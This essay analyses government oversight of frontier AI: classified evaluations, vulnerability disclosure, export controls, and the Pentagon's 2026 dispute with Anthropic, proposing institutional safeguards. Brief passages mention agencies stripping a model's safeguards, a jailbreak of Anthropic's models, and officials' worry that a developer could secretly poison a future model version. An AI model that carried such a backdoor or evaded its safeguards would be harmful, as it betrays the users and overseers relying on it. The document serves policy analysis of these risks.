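The EU AI Act avoids the problem of secret judgments partly by exempting AI systems that are only for military, defense or national security purposes from its requirements (Article 2(3)). The exemption applies to private contractors as well as public agencies. The preamble's reasons are that national security is the responsibility of each member state and that international law is a better framework for military AI.

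The exemption has limits. If a company sells the same system to an army and a hospital, the company must meet the act's requirements for that system. If an agency later uses a military system for ordinary policing, the act applies to that use. Separate rules in the act require developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market to assess and reduce serious risks. An intelligence service that buys such a model therefore gets one that has been through a civilian process.

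However, that process may not cover what the service does next. The service might remove the model's safeguards, train it further on secret data and connect it to military networks. If the resulting system is only for national security, the act doesn't require anyone to show a regulator that it is reliable or secure. National laws may require some checks, but in many cases the agency would judge its own system, as the US Energy Department did with its weapons factories. Civilian regulators would also not find out what the agency learned when the model failed, even if the commercial version had the same fault.

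### Comparing civilian and classified results

Governments could test how much civilian judges lose by working without secrets. CAISI or UK AISI could evaluate 20 new models using only unclassified information, while an NSA team evaluated the same versions using everything it knew, classified or not. Both teams would have the same amount of computing power and would record their verdicts before seeing each other's. Reviewers with security clearances and no use for the models would then examine every disagreement.

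A civilian body could make the decisions and ask the NSA about specific threats if secret information changed only one or two verdicts, but relying on a judge without clearances would be unsafe if it changed half of them. If the secrets nearly always led the NSA to keep models from outsiders, and hardly ever from its own staff, that pattern would be worth investigating.

The NSA team might also do better because it is more skilled. To test this, a second NSA team could evaluate the models with only the unclassified information. If it did as well as the first team, civilian bodies would mainly need better staff, as NIST did with Dual_EC. If it missed the same dangers as the civilians, the first team's advantage would come from the secrets, as the NSA's may have with the DES tables.

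Lipner's proposal would produce useful evidence even without an experiment. After each classified evaluation, the NSA could try to write an unclassified explanation that supports the same verdict. If someone outside the agency checked these attempts, the share that failed would roughly measure how often a civilian judge needs the agency's secrets.

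## Does a government head start protect the public?

The secrets unavailable to a civilian judge would include software flaws that the government has found but not reported. How agencies handle those flaws largely determines whether early access to a frontier model makes anyone outside the government safer.

Supporters of early access expect agencies to report flaws in widely used software, so that its makers can fix them before attackers have a similar model. But agencies that also break into foreign networks have a reason to keep some flaws secret. Giving only the government the model for a month may also delay repairs by banks and software companies, which could otherwise use it to check their own systems.

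### EternalBlue

The best-known software flaw that the NSA kept secret was in Microsoft Windows. The agency wrote an exploit for it called EternalBlue and used it for more than five years before warning Microsoft, former officials told The Washington Post. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, one of the NSA tools it had obtained. Attackers then built the exploit into the malware WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in May, and NotPetya, which crippled companies around the world in June. Flashpoint (2017), a security company, called both memorable for their destructive spread.

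Attackers didn't have to rediscover this flaw, because the exploit itself leaked. The NSA's defenders can fairly point out that the patch was two months old when WannaCry struck, so many victims could have protected themselves. But an earlier warning would have given those victims years to update instead of weeks.

### How the government decides whether to report a flaw

The leak increased pressure on the government to explain how it handled such flaws, Dark Reading (2017) reported. In November 2017 the White House published the charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the procedure for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it. The "equities" are the agencies' competing interests. Under the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), a decision goes through these steps:

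1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, not yet public, submits it to the process's secretariat and recommends reporting or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with a stake in the flaw have five business days to agree or object. If any object, experts from the agencies try to settle the matter within seven business days.
4. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if it cannot reach consensus.
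5. An agency that disagrees can appeal through the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to report the flaw, the government tells the maker, within seven business days when possible. If the decision is to keep it, the board reconsiders every year.

Ten bodies sit on the board: the Departments of Defense, Justice, State, Treasury, Homeland Security, Energy and Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and runs the secretariat, which receives submissions, organizes discussions and keeps records. If someone finds a flaw in NSA-approved cryptography, the NSA is responsible for submitting it.

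The charter favors disclosure "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these against the flaw's value for spying or military operations and whether agencies could get the same result another way. It also considers the effect on relations with companies and foreign governments.

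Civilian departments can therefore outvote the NSA, a protection the June 2026 order does not provide when the agency's director designates a model. But the process lets agreements with companies or foreign partners restrict what the government discloses. This gap could matter for AI because the June order provides for nondisclosure requirements when developers give agencies early access. Those requirements are presumably meant to protect the model, but if officials wrote them broadly, the requirements might also cover flaws that agencies found using the model.

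The published counts reveal little. In 2015 the NSA said that it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them before disclosing them. An official report for 2023 listed 39 disclosed flaws, ten of which the board had first considered in earlier years. The report did not include the number of flaws the government kept secret.

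A process of this size may not be able to handle the number of flaws AI could find. Michael Daniel, who oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argues in *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) that the government needs to change how it keeps flaws for offensive use because many more are coming. If the board spent ten minutes on each of 10,000 flaws, it would need more than 1,600 hours. Officials would have to delegate most decisions, perhaps to the agencies that found the flaws.

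### How often others find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw is safest when nobody else is likely to find it. Two studies from 2017 give different estimates of that risk.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits for flaws that were unknown to the public when their owners obtained them. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, they estimated that other people find and publicly disclose about 5.7 percent of such flaws in a year. On average, the flaws went undisclosed for almost seven years.

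In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other software, and looked for any that separate people had reported. They estimated that 15 to 20 percent of such flaws are found independently at least twice within a year.

The two teams measured different things. RAND's figure may be too low because the team could not count cases where a rival spy agency found a flaw and kept quiet. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied popular software that many researchers were searching at once, so their figure may be too high for obscure industrial equipment.

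Even the lower rate matters when an agency holds many flaws. Suppose it finds 100 and withholds them all for 30 days. At 5.7 percent a year, others have about a 0.5 percent chance of finding any given flaw in that time. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that others find at least one of the 100 is about 38 percent, or 1 − 0.943^(100 × 30/365).

| Flaws withheld | At 5.7% a year | At 20% a year |
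|---|---|---|
| 10 flaws for 30 days | 5% | 17% |
| 100 flaws for 30 days | 38% | 84% |
| 100 flaws for 90 days | 76% | More than 99% |

Among 100 flaws over 30 days, the expected number of rediscoveries is small, about 0.5 at the lower rate and 1.8 at the higher one. Whether that is acceptable depends on the flaws, because one in a hospital's main record system could do more harm than the other 99 together.

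The assumption that each rediscovery is independent of the others is also doubtful with AI. Once a foreign government gets a comparable model and scans the same software, it could find dozens of the same flaws in a week. For a given average rate, this clustering makes a rediscovery less likely in any particular month, but a bad month would bring many more of them.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether AI raises the rate at which separate parties find the same flaw. The security company VulnCheck found that only two of roughly 2,500 flaws reported in Anthropic's public ledger for Project Glasswing were marked as duplicates, which suggests the model was mostly finding flaws others had missed. However, the ledger shows whether someone already knew about a flaw, not how soon another model would find it. In Anthropic's tests after the Fable 5 dispute, weaker models found the same flaws as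 Fable 5, although the testers had given them the same prompts as Fable 5.

The flaws may also be getting more dangerous. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* that Google found the ones AI discovers are more likely to let an attacker run code on someone else's computer.

### What early access has repaired so far

Project Glasswing is a private program but gives the best public evidence of how much defenders can repair with a head start. In its first month, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of those flaws, about 6 percent (Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

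Progress was still slow five months into the program. VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws and 2,096 that Anthropic had reported but that had no confirmed fix. More than 90 percent of the findings had not reached the people who maintain the software. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, contact the maintainers and write a patch that does not break anything. Many maintainers have little time for this, and some asked Anthropic to slow down, according to a news story reposted on longform.social.

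These counts probably understate the benefit because they leave out repairs that partner companies made to their own software. Anthropic also waits up to 90 days before publishing a flaw, as is standard in the industry, so public records lag behind the work. But outsiders cannot check how much is missing. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that the company withheld details and expected people to trust it.

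If repairs take this long, most of the flaws will still be open when a 30-day head start ends. An agency can do more for its own networks in that time, because it can switch off a vulnerable feature or isolate a machine while it waits for a patch. Testing with Mythos uncovered flaws in secret US government systems (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*). Fixing those flaws would protect the public indirectly, but a local hospital would benefit directly only if the agency reported flaws in software the hospital also used.

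The June order is meant to speed up repairs through a clearinghouse. In the text published in the Federal Register, Trump told the Treasury Secretary to set it up within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director and the heads of the NSA and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, decide which are most urgent and help distribute patches.

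The White House launched Gold Eagle, its AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse, on July 14. Analysts were already asking whether it could get flaws fixed as well as find more (Hsiao, 2026, *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap*). It cannot order companies to fix anything. At the launch, the administration did not specify which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data (SC Media, 2026, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*). Experts thought the government's promises were overblown but expected some help in deciding what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

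Data protection matters because a list of confirmed, unpatched flaws is valuable to any attacker, as the theft of the NSA's tools showed. The list would be just as useful to the NSA's own hackers. The order does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process or forbid agencies from exploiting the flaws that companies submit. A company that suspected agencies of doing so might stop contributing, and the clearinghouse would then protect fewer people.

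### The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026

On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged a faster upgrade. The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In its guidance, the NSA lists several common encryption methods to remove but does not say that anyone has broken them, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*.

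Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies did not say whether they had found the same ones. They said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

Outsiders still don't know which methods are weak. Soghoian (2026), a cybersecurity expert, points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's short statement (NIST, 2026) named no algorithms. Soghoian also cites Filippo Valsorda's unconfirmed inference that the discovery may be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to upgrade quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts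 urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

The case for secrecy is stronger here than with most software flaws. A maker can often patch a program in days, but replacing the encryption in banks, phones and power stations takes years, and a published attack would work against all of them in the meantime. The government also warned the public, which an agency interested only in exploitation would have avoided.

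But the delay gave the NSA an advantage. The companies and the government had been discussing the subject privately since the summer, according to VandeHei. During those months the agency could have learned which encryption was weak while most people using it had no reason to hurry. An agency that stores intercepted messages could also use that knowledge to read old ones.

Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew about the weaknesses before the companies did. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid. This is slight evidence that the NSA did not already know. However, his agency had heard about the discovery from its American partner, so he may not have known what the NSA had already found.

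The NSA is considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant AI code-breaking result, two anonymous people told Reuters, as carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). It may also require security clearances for the most sensitive research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such work at its request. A first look could help officials plan an orderly switch to new encryption, but it would also tell the agency's codebreakers about every new weakness before the people who rely on the encryption learn of it.

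One of the sources said the pause had lasted nearly two months at Anthropic and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, the pause has also used up most of the time American researchers had to find more weaknesses first. OpenAI's Sam Altman nevertheless thinks the government is right to decide how companies conduct this research and who sees the results.

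### Records that would separate repair from exploitation

The most useful record would list, for every flaw an agency found with an early model, when the agency found it, when it told the maker, when a patch came out and whether anyone used the flaw in an operation before the patch.

The dates on which an agency reports flaws matter more than the total it reports. Two agencies could each find 100 flaws and eventually report 90, one within two days and the other after using them for a month to break into foreign networks. Both would have a 90 percent disclosure rate, but only the first would have used its head start mainly for repair.

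Investigators could compare these dates with the access logs that officials reportedly plan to keep during the 30-day review. If the NSA's offensive teams ran most of the searches, and the flaws they found took much longer to reach makers than those found by its defensive teams, that would suggest exploitation. Some delays would have innocent causes, such as the time needed to confirm a flaw, so the time private Glasswing partners took to report similar flaws would be a fair baseline.

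The Equities Review Board's records would show how many flaws agencies submitted, how many they kept secret and whether they failed to submit any they had found with AI. For the December discoveries, investigators would need to know when each company told the government, whether the board considered the matter and who argued for delay. Operational details would have to stay secret, but the government could publish how many flaws it withheld and how long it typically took to report the others.

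## Can control over release be traded for access?

Agencies get early access to frontier models mostly because developers agree to it. Developers may have commercial or patriotic reasons to agree, but they also know that the government can stop them from selling. If officials withhold a license until a company gives them something they want, what looks like a safety judgment may be a bargain. The US government made such bargains over encryption in the 1990s, and in 2026 it threatened an AI developer with two other powers during a contract dispute.

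### How an export license works

The Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. Under a 1995 executive order by President Clinton, the Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review any license application. Commerce has nine days to pass an application on, and the other departments then have 30 days to respond. A department that misses the deadline can no longer object, and one that wants to refuse a license must cite a legal basis.

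If the departments disagree, the Commerce official who chairs an interagency committee makes the decision. Any of them can appeal, first to a more senior committee that decides by majority vote, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the president. The Defense Department therefore helps decide whether a company can export a product that Defense may want to buy. Commerce can also attach conditions to a license, such as limits on who may use the product.

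Most license requirements appear in published rules, but Commerce can also impose one on a single company by letter when it sees a risk that a product will end up in, for example, a foreign military or intelligence program. The requirement takes effect immediately, and Commerce does not have to publish the letter or treat competitors the same way. In August 2022, Nvidia received such a letter about selling its A100 and H100 AI chips to China and Russia. Six weeks later, Commerce published a general rule on advanced chips, which let outsiders see the technical limits it was using. The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline also came as a letter to one company.

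Under export regulations, an engineer who shows controlled source code or technical data to a foreign colleague is exporting it to the colleague's home country, even if both are in California. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule exempts permanent residents. It exists because people can take knowledge home with them. This reasoning fits an employee who works with a model's code better than a chatbot customer, who sees only the model's answers.

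Companies have few ways to challenge these decisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to sue federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution, but negotiating will usually be quicker.

### Stronger encryption in return for spare keys

In the early 1990s, the United States treated most encryption software as a weapon. Companies could generally export it only with keys of about 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for the NSA to try them all.

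Lotus, a software company owned by IBM, negotiated a compromise for its email and office program Notes. The international edition released in 1996 used a 64-bit key for each message. The program encrypted 24 of those bits so that only the NSA could read them, and attached them to the message. The NSA then had to search only the other 40 bits, while anyone else had to search all 64, which takes about 17 million (2<sup>24</sup>) times as much work.

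Foreign customers got much better protection against criminals and other governments but almost none against the NSA. Lotus announced the arrangement publicly, but many users did not know about it. A Swedish newspaper reported in 1997 that these users included members of parliament and tax officials.

Clinton offered the whole industry a similar bargain. In November 1996 he signed Executive Order 13026, which moved commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department's control. The order also let the Justice Department, whose FBI agents wanted to read suspects' messages, review license applications. Under the rule Commerce published on December 30, companies could export 56-bit products for the next two years if they committed to building key recovery into later ones. In a key-recovery system, someone keeps a spare key or the means to reconstruct one,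 and the government can obtain it with legal authority. Companies had to submit a business plan with milestones, and Commerce renewed its permission every six months if they were making progress. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length.

The promise did not make the 56-bit products safer to export. A foreign criminal could misuse one just as easily whether or not its maker was working on key recovery. The government instead gained future access to other people's messages.

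The government restricted encryption because strong codes would stop it from reading the messages of spies, terrorists and criminals, so access to those messages was itself the security benefit it wanted. Access and security are easier to separate for AI models, because giving the NSA a copy of a model does not stop a customer from using another copy to attack a hospital.

The bargain did not last. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in under three days. By the end of the year, the government had dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit exports. In January 2000, the Commerce Department let companies export encryption of any strength to private customers in most countries after a one-time technical review. Foreign companies were already selling strong encryption, and American companies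 and many members of Congress wanted the limits removed.

Officials could still examine products before export, but they had not obtained widespread key recovery. The government relaxed its controls in 2000 mainly because they were failing and costing American companies sales, not because the industry had accepted key recovery.

### When the government bought every picture

Commercial satellite companies need a license from the Commerce Department, and US military and intelligence agencies are among their biggest customers. A 1994 directive by President Clinton set the terms for the first high-resolution satellites. The government could order a company to stop collecting or selling images when national security or foreign policy required it, a power known as shutter control. The company also had to transmit its data in a format the government could still use during those periods, so the government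 could cut off other customers and keep its own access.

When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, the Pentagon's National Imagery and Mapping Agency paid a company called Space Imaging about $1.9 million a month for exclusive rights to its satellite images of the war zone, instead of the government using shutter control. The company's Ikonos satellite could show objects about a meter across. The deal prevented news organizations, aid groups, and anyone who might pass the images to the Taliban from buying them.

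The purchase gave the agency both access to the pictures and secrecy. Neither alone explains the deal, since the agency could have bought the same pictures without exclusive rights, and officials could have imposed shutter control without paying. The purchase also avoided a formal order that news organizations might have challenged in court. Critics called it "checkbook shutter control", but it was at least an open purchase with a price, it ended after two months, and it did not require officials to declare that the pictures were too dangerous to sell.

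In 2003, President George W. Bush told agencies to rely on commercial satellites as much as was practical, which made the government an even more important customer. The licensing rules later became less restrictive. Since 2020, Commerce has sorted satellites into three tiers:

- In the first, foreign companies already sell similar images, so the government imposes few limits and gives up shutter control.
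- Satellites in the second tier have only American competitors, and the government keeps the power to restrict them temporarily.
- For satellites that can do something new, Commerce can add temporary conditions at the request of the Defense or State Department. These normally expire within three years.

In 2023, Commerce removed 39 of these temporary conditions. Applied to AI, the rule would require officials to ask whether foreign customers could already get a similar capability elsewhere before restricting a model. Anthropic's finding that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 would have been relevant to the June controls. A tier system would give a company a specific fact to dispute, although the government would still have an interest as a customer.

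### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The government can also demand a product directly. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept orders he considers necessary for national defense and to fill them before other customers' orders. The Pentagon routinely uses these priority orders for parts and materials.

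A priority order could give an agency first claim on the computing capacity behind a frontier model, without officials having to say that the customers who had to wait were unsafe.

It is less clear whether the government could use the law to change what a developer sells. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can refuse a priority order if the buyer will not accept the company's usual terms of sale, or if the order is for a product the company does not supply. An AI developer could argue that its limits on use are part of its usual terms. The government could reply that it wants the same model under a contract without those limits, which requires no new work. If the developer had trained the limits into the model, it would have a better argument that the government was ordering a different product.

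### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

This question came up in a dispute over Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the most detailed public account of the dispute, Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model.

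In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. His first argument was about release safety, because it was about whether the model was fit for a particular user and purpose. The second was more about what a government should be allowed to do.

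Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Claude both as too dangerous to use and as essential.

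Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. His formal determination followed on March 3. The department had never before given the label to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

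### Conflicting rulings in August and September

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. Judge Rita Lin, in the federal court for the Northern District of California, reviewed the designation under that law, along with Trump's wider ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She temporarily blocked all three in March and ruled against them on August 27.

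Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo written after Hegseth had announced the decision. The law also required him to explain why less intrusive measures would not work, and nothing in the record showed that he had considered any.

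Emil Michael, who wrote the memo, had a conflict of interest because he was judging the danger posed by Anthropic while negotiating with it for better contract terms. The department's own regulations require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He said that his office had taken over such assessments because of its expertise in AI. On March 2 he called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

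The other case went to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which reviewed a determination under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

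On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department "had ample support" for finding a national-security risk in continuing to use Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The rulings differ on how far to trust the department's judgment, but both can stand because they concern different laws. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain under the 2018 law. It does not revive Trump's ban on any agency using Claude or Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic. While defending the designation before Lin, government lawyers accepted that it would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges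 to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

Both disputes may continue. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal Lin's decision. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

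### The case for the Pentagon

A buyer can set its own terms and turn down products that don't meet them. Hegseth also argued that elected leaders, not company executives, should decide how the military fights. Anthropic accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could decline to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

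The department also argued that a supplier's control over its model is a risk in itself. A military unit might build its planning around Claude, and Anthropic might then object to an operation. Michael's memo warned that the company might disable the model or change its behavior during combat. Michael also stated that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. A commander could reasonably reject a tool that came with that condition. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

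Evidence in the California case undermined some of these fears. Anthropic showed evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it, and the government did not rebut this. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. The department and its contractors test each new version before using it, but tests can miss behavior that appears only in rare situations, so the worry is legitimate. Lin noted, however, that it applies to any company's AI model.

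The government could answer that Anthropic had more motive for sabotage than other suppliers because it had objected to some lawful uses. Lin thought open disagreement over a contract was not evidence of secret sabotage. Even if she was wrong, the motive would be a better reason to exclude Claude from military systems than to order contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

The argument about dependence also applies to the government. Hospitals and banks that build their defenses around a model have the same reason to worry about officials who can make a developer withdraw it overnight.

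### What would show a trade

One sign of a trade is a condition that does nothing to reduce the stated risk. In August 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 chip sales in China in return for export licenses. That payment would not make the chip less useful to the Chinese military. With AI models, a demand for test access would not be suspicious, since officials learn about risks by testing. A demand for cheaper operational use, reserved computing capacity or looser contract terms would be harder to explain on safety grounds.

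Timing can be another sign, if officials lift a restriction soon after they get access and nothing else has changed. Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* reported that in April 2026 the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply-chain designation and use Mythos. A company that might sabotage its products would be more dangerous with a more powerful model, so the administration's new interest in Anthropic is easier to explain by what Mythos could do than by a drop in that risk. But some White House officials may never have believed in the risk, and the Pentagon did not drop its case.

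The timing of Commerce's decision to lift the June controls is harder to interpret, because Anthropic had by then both blocked the jailbreak and promised the government more access. A useful comparison would be a company that fixed a similar problem but refused to give extra access. If Commerce kept its controls on that company, access was probably one of the conditions for lifting Anthropic's. Drafts of the agreements would also help, especially if they showed who first proposed the extra access and whether Commerce had already accepted the safety fix.

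In his ultimatum, Hegseth explicitly threatened to restrict Anthropic's business unless it accepted his terms. Even the D.C. Circuit, which later ruled for him, wrote in its April order that the "impetus" for the designation was Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses. This is better evidence of attempted bargaining than anything known about the June controls. However, Hegseth wanted fewer limits on how the department could use a model it already had, and he did not try to stop the model's public release. Lin also concluded that the government's main motive was to punish criticism, not to win the negotiation. The episode shows that officials were willing to use a security label as leverage over a developer, but it does not show that they have used a release decision that way.

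Later trades might not need an explicit threat. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment when it signed its own agreement for classified work the next day. OpenAI and Google both accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard, although they say their agreements respect the same two limits as Anthropic's. Just Security describes a style of government in which officials control access to something valuable and use that control to reward allies and punish enemies. In such a system, a developer might offer early access before anyone asks. Investigators would then find no record of a demand, so they would have to compare how officials treated willing and reluctant companies whose models posed similar risks.

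## Arrangements that could reduce the conflict

Investigators may never find proof of a trade, so changing how the government decides may work better, either by reducing what officials gain from a biased verdict or by letting someone else correct it. Most of the proposed arrangements address one kind of error better than the other. For example, a right to sue helps a bank that officials have kept from using a model, but nobody is likely to sue because an intelligence agency got one too easily.

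| Arrangement | Effect on excess restriction | Effect on excess leniency | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating testers from users inside an agency | Small reduction | Reduction | Two teams of scarce experts, and later operational use |
| Outside assessors | Reduction, if they can record dissent | Reduction, if they can record dissent | Extra time, and more people who know the secrets |
| Published criteria for trusted partners | Reduction | Little | The work of keeping them up to date |
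| Written reasons and court review | Reduction | Little | Slower action in an emergency |
| Evaluators inside companies | Little | Reduces developers' leniency, not agencies' | Developers share trade secrets |
| An allied government's second opinion | Reduction | Small reduction | One more place where someone could steal the model |
| A separate regulator | Reduction | Reduction, if it covers government users | Time to build, and many cleared staff |

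### Keeping testers and users apart

The smallest change would leave the NSA in charge of its tests but separate the people who run them from the people who use models to spy or to defend networks. The testers would have their own managers and budget, and nobody would judge their work by how quickly the agency adopted a model. They could run an unreleased model only to measure it, and only on practice networks. Operational teams would get no accounts until the testers had recorded a verdict. The agency would log who ran the model, when and against what, and an outside inspector would read the logs.

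Officials could do most of this without Congress. They would need to amend their requirements for the 30-day access period to prohibit operational use, and let an outsider read the access logs.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains a similar distinction. Its July text counts giving someone a model as deployment unless the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate it. "Sole purpose" would be stricter, because under "primary purpose" an agency could spend most of its time on tests and still do some spying.

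Separation mainly limits leniency, since the testers would face less pressure from colleagues waiting to use the model. It also removes one motive for dragging out a review, because a longer review would give the agency no extra operational time with the model. But defenders would lose weeks of practice on real networks, and that practice is one of the best arguments for early access. An exception could let defensive teams use the model to scan government networks during the review if they promptly reported every flaw to the software's maker.

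A harder problem is that one director would still command both groups, so even well-separated testers would be advising someone who wants the models.

### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department name federally funded research centers as outside assessors of the government's AI tests. Its candidates include the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and centers run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, the program in which outside assessors check cloud services before federal agencies use them.

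The Defense Department, which wants the models, would choose and pay the centers that assess whether a model counts as a covered frontier model. A center that embarrassed the department might worry about its next contract. The federation's conclusion that these centers have no stake in the outcome, since developers don't fund them, is therefore too strong. NIST could instead choose the assessor for each model and pay it from a separate fund.

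An assessor could catch errors in both directions, such as a threshold that is too low or a test that leaves out unreliable behavior. But it would offer little protection if agencies could ignore it in secret. Agencies would need to answer its objections in writing, and an outside body, such as the congressional intelligence committees, would need to see both the written objections and the replies.

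Under the federation's second proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for choosing trusted partners based on an organization's function. An electricity company could qualify because it runs part of the grid, whatever its relations with the White House. A company that officials left off the list could point to a criterion it met and ask why. Publishing the criteria would reveal very little, since they need not include test questions or what the government knows about a particular applicant.

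### Reasons, deadlines and courts

When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it gave Anthropic no due process, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The institute objects that officials had to improvise with legal powers not designed for frontier AI, and it wants Congress to fix this. It takes no position on whether the controls were wise.

A better procedure would start by requiring officials who restrict a model to state in writing the risk, the evidence for it, the users it applies to, and why a narrower measure would not work. They could put secret evidence in a classified annex and publish the rest. If they also wanted to protect the government's own computing supply, they would have to either disclose that motive or omit it from a document that a judge might later read.

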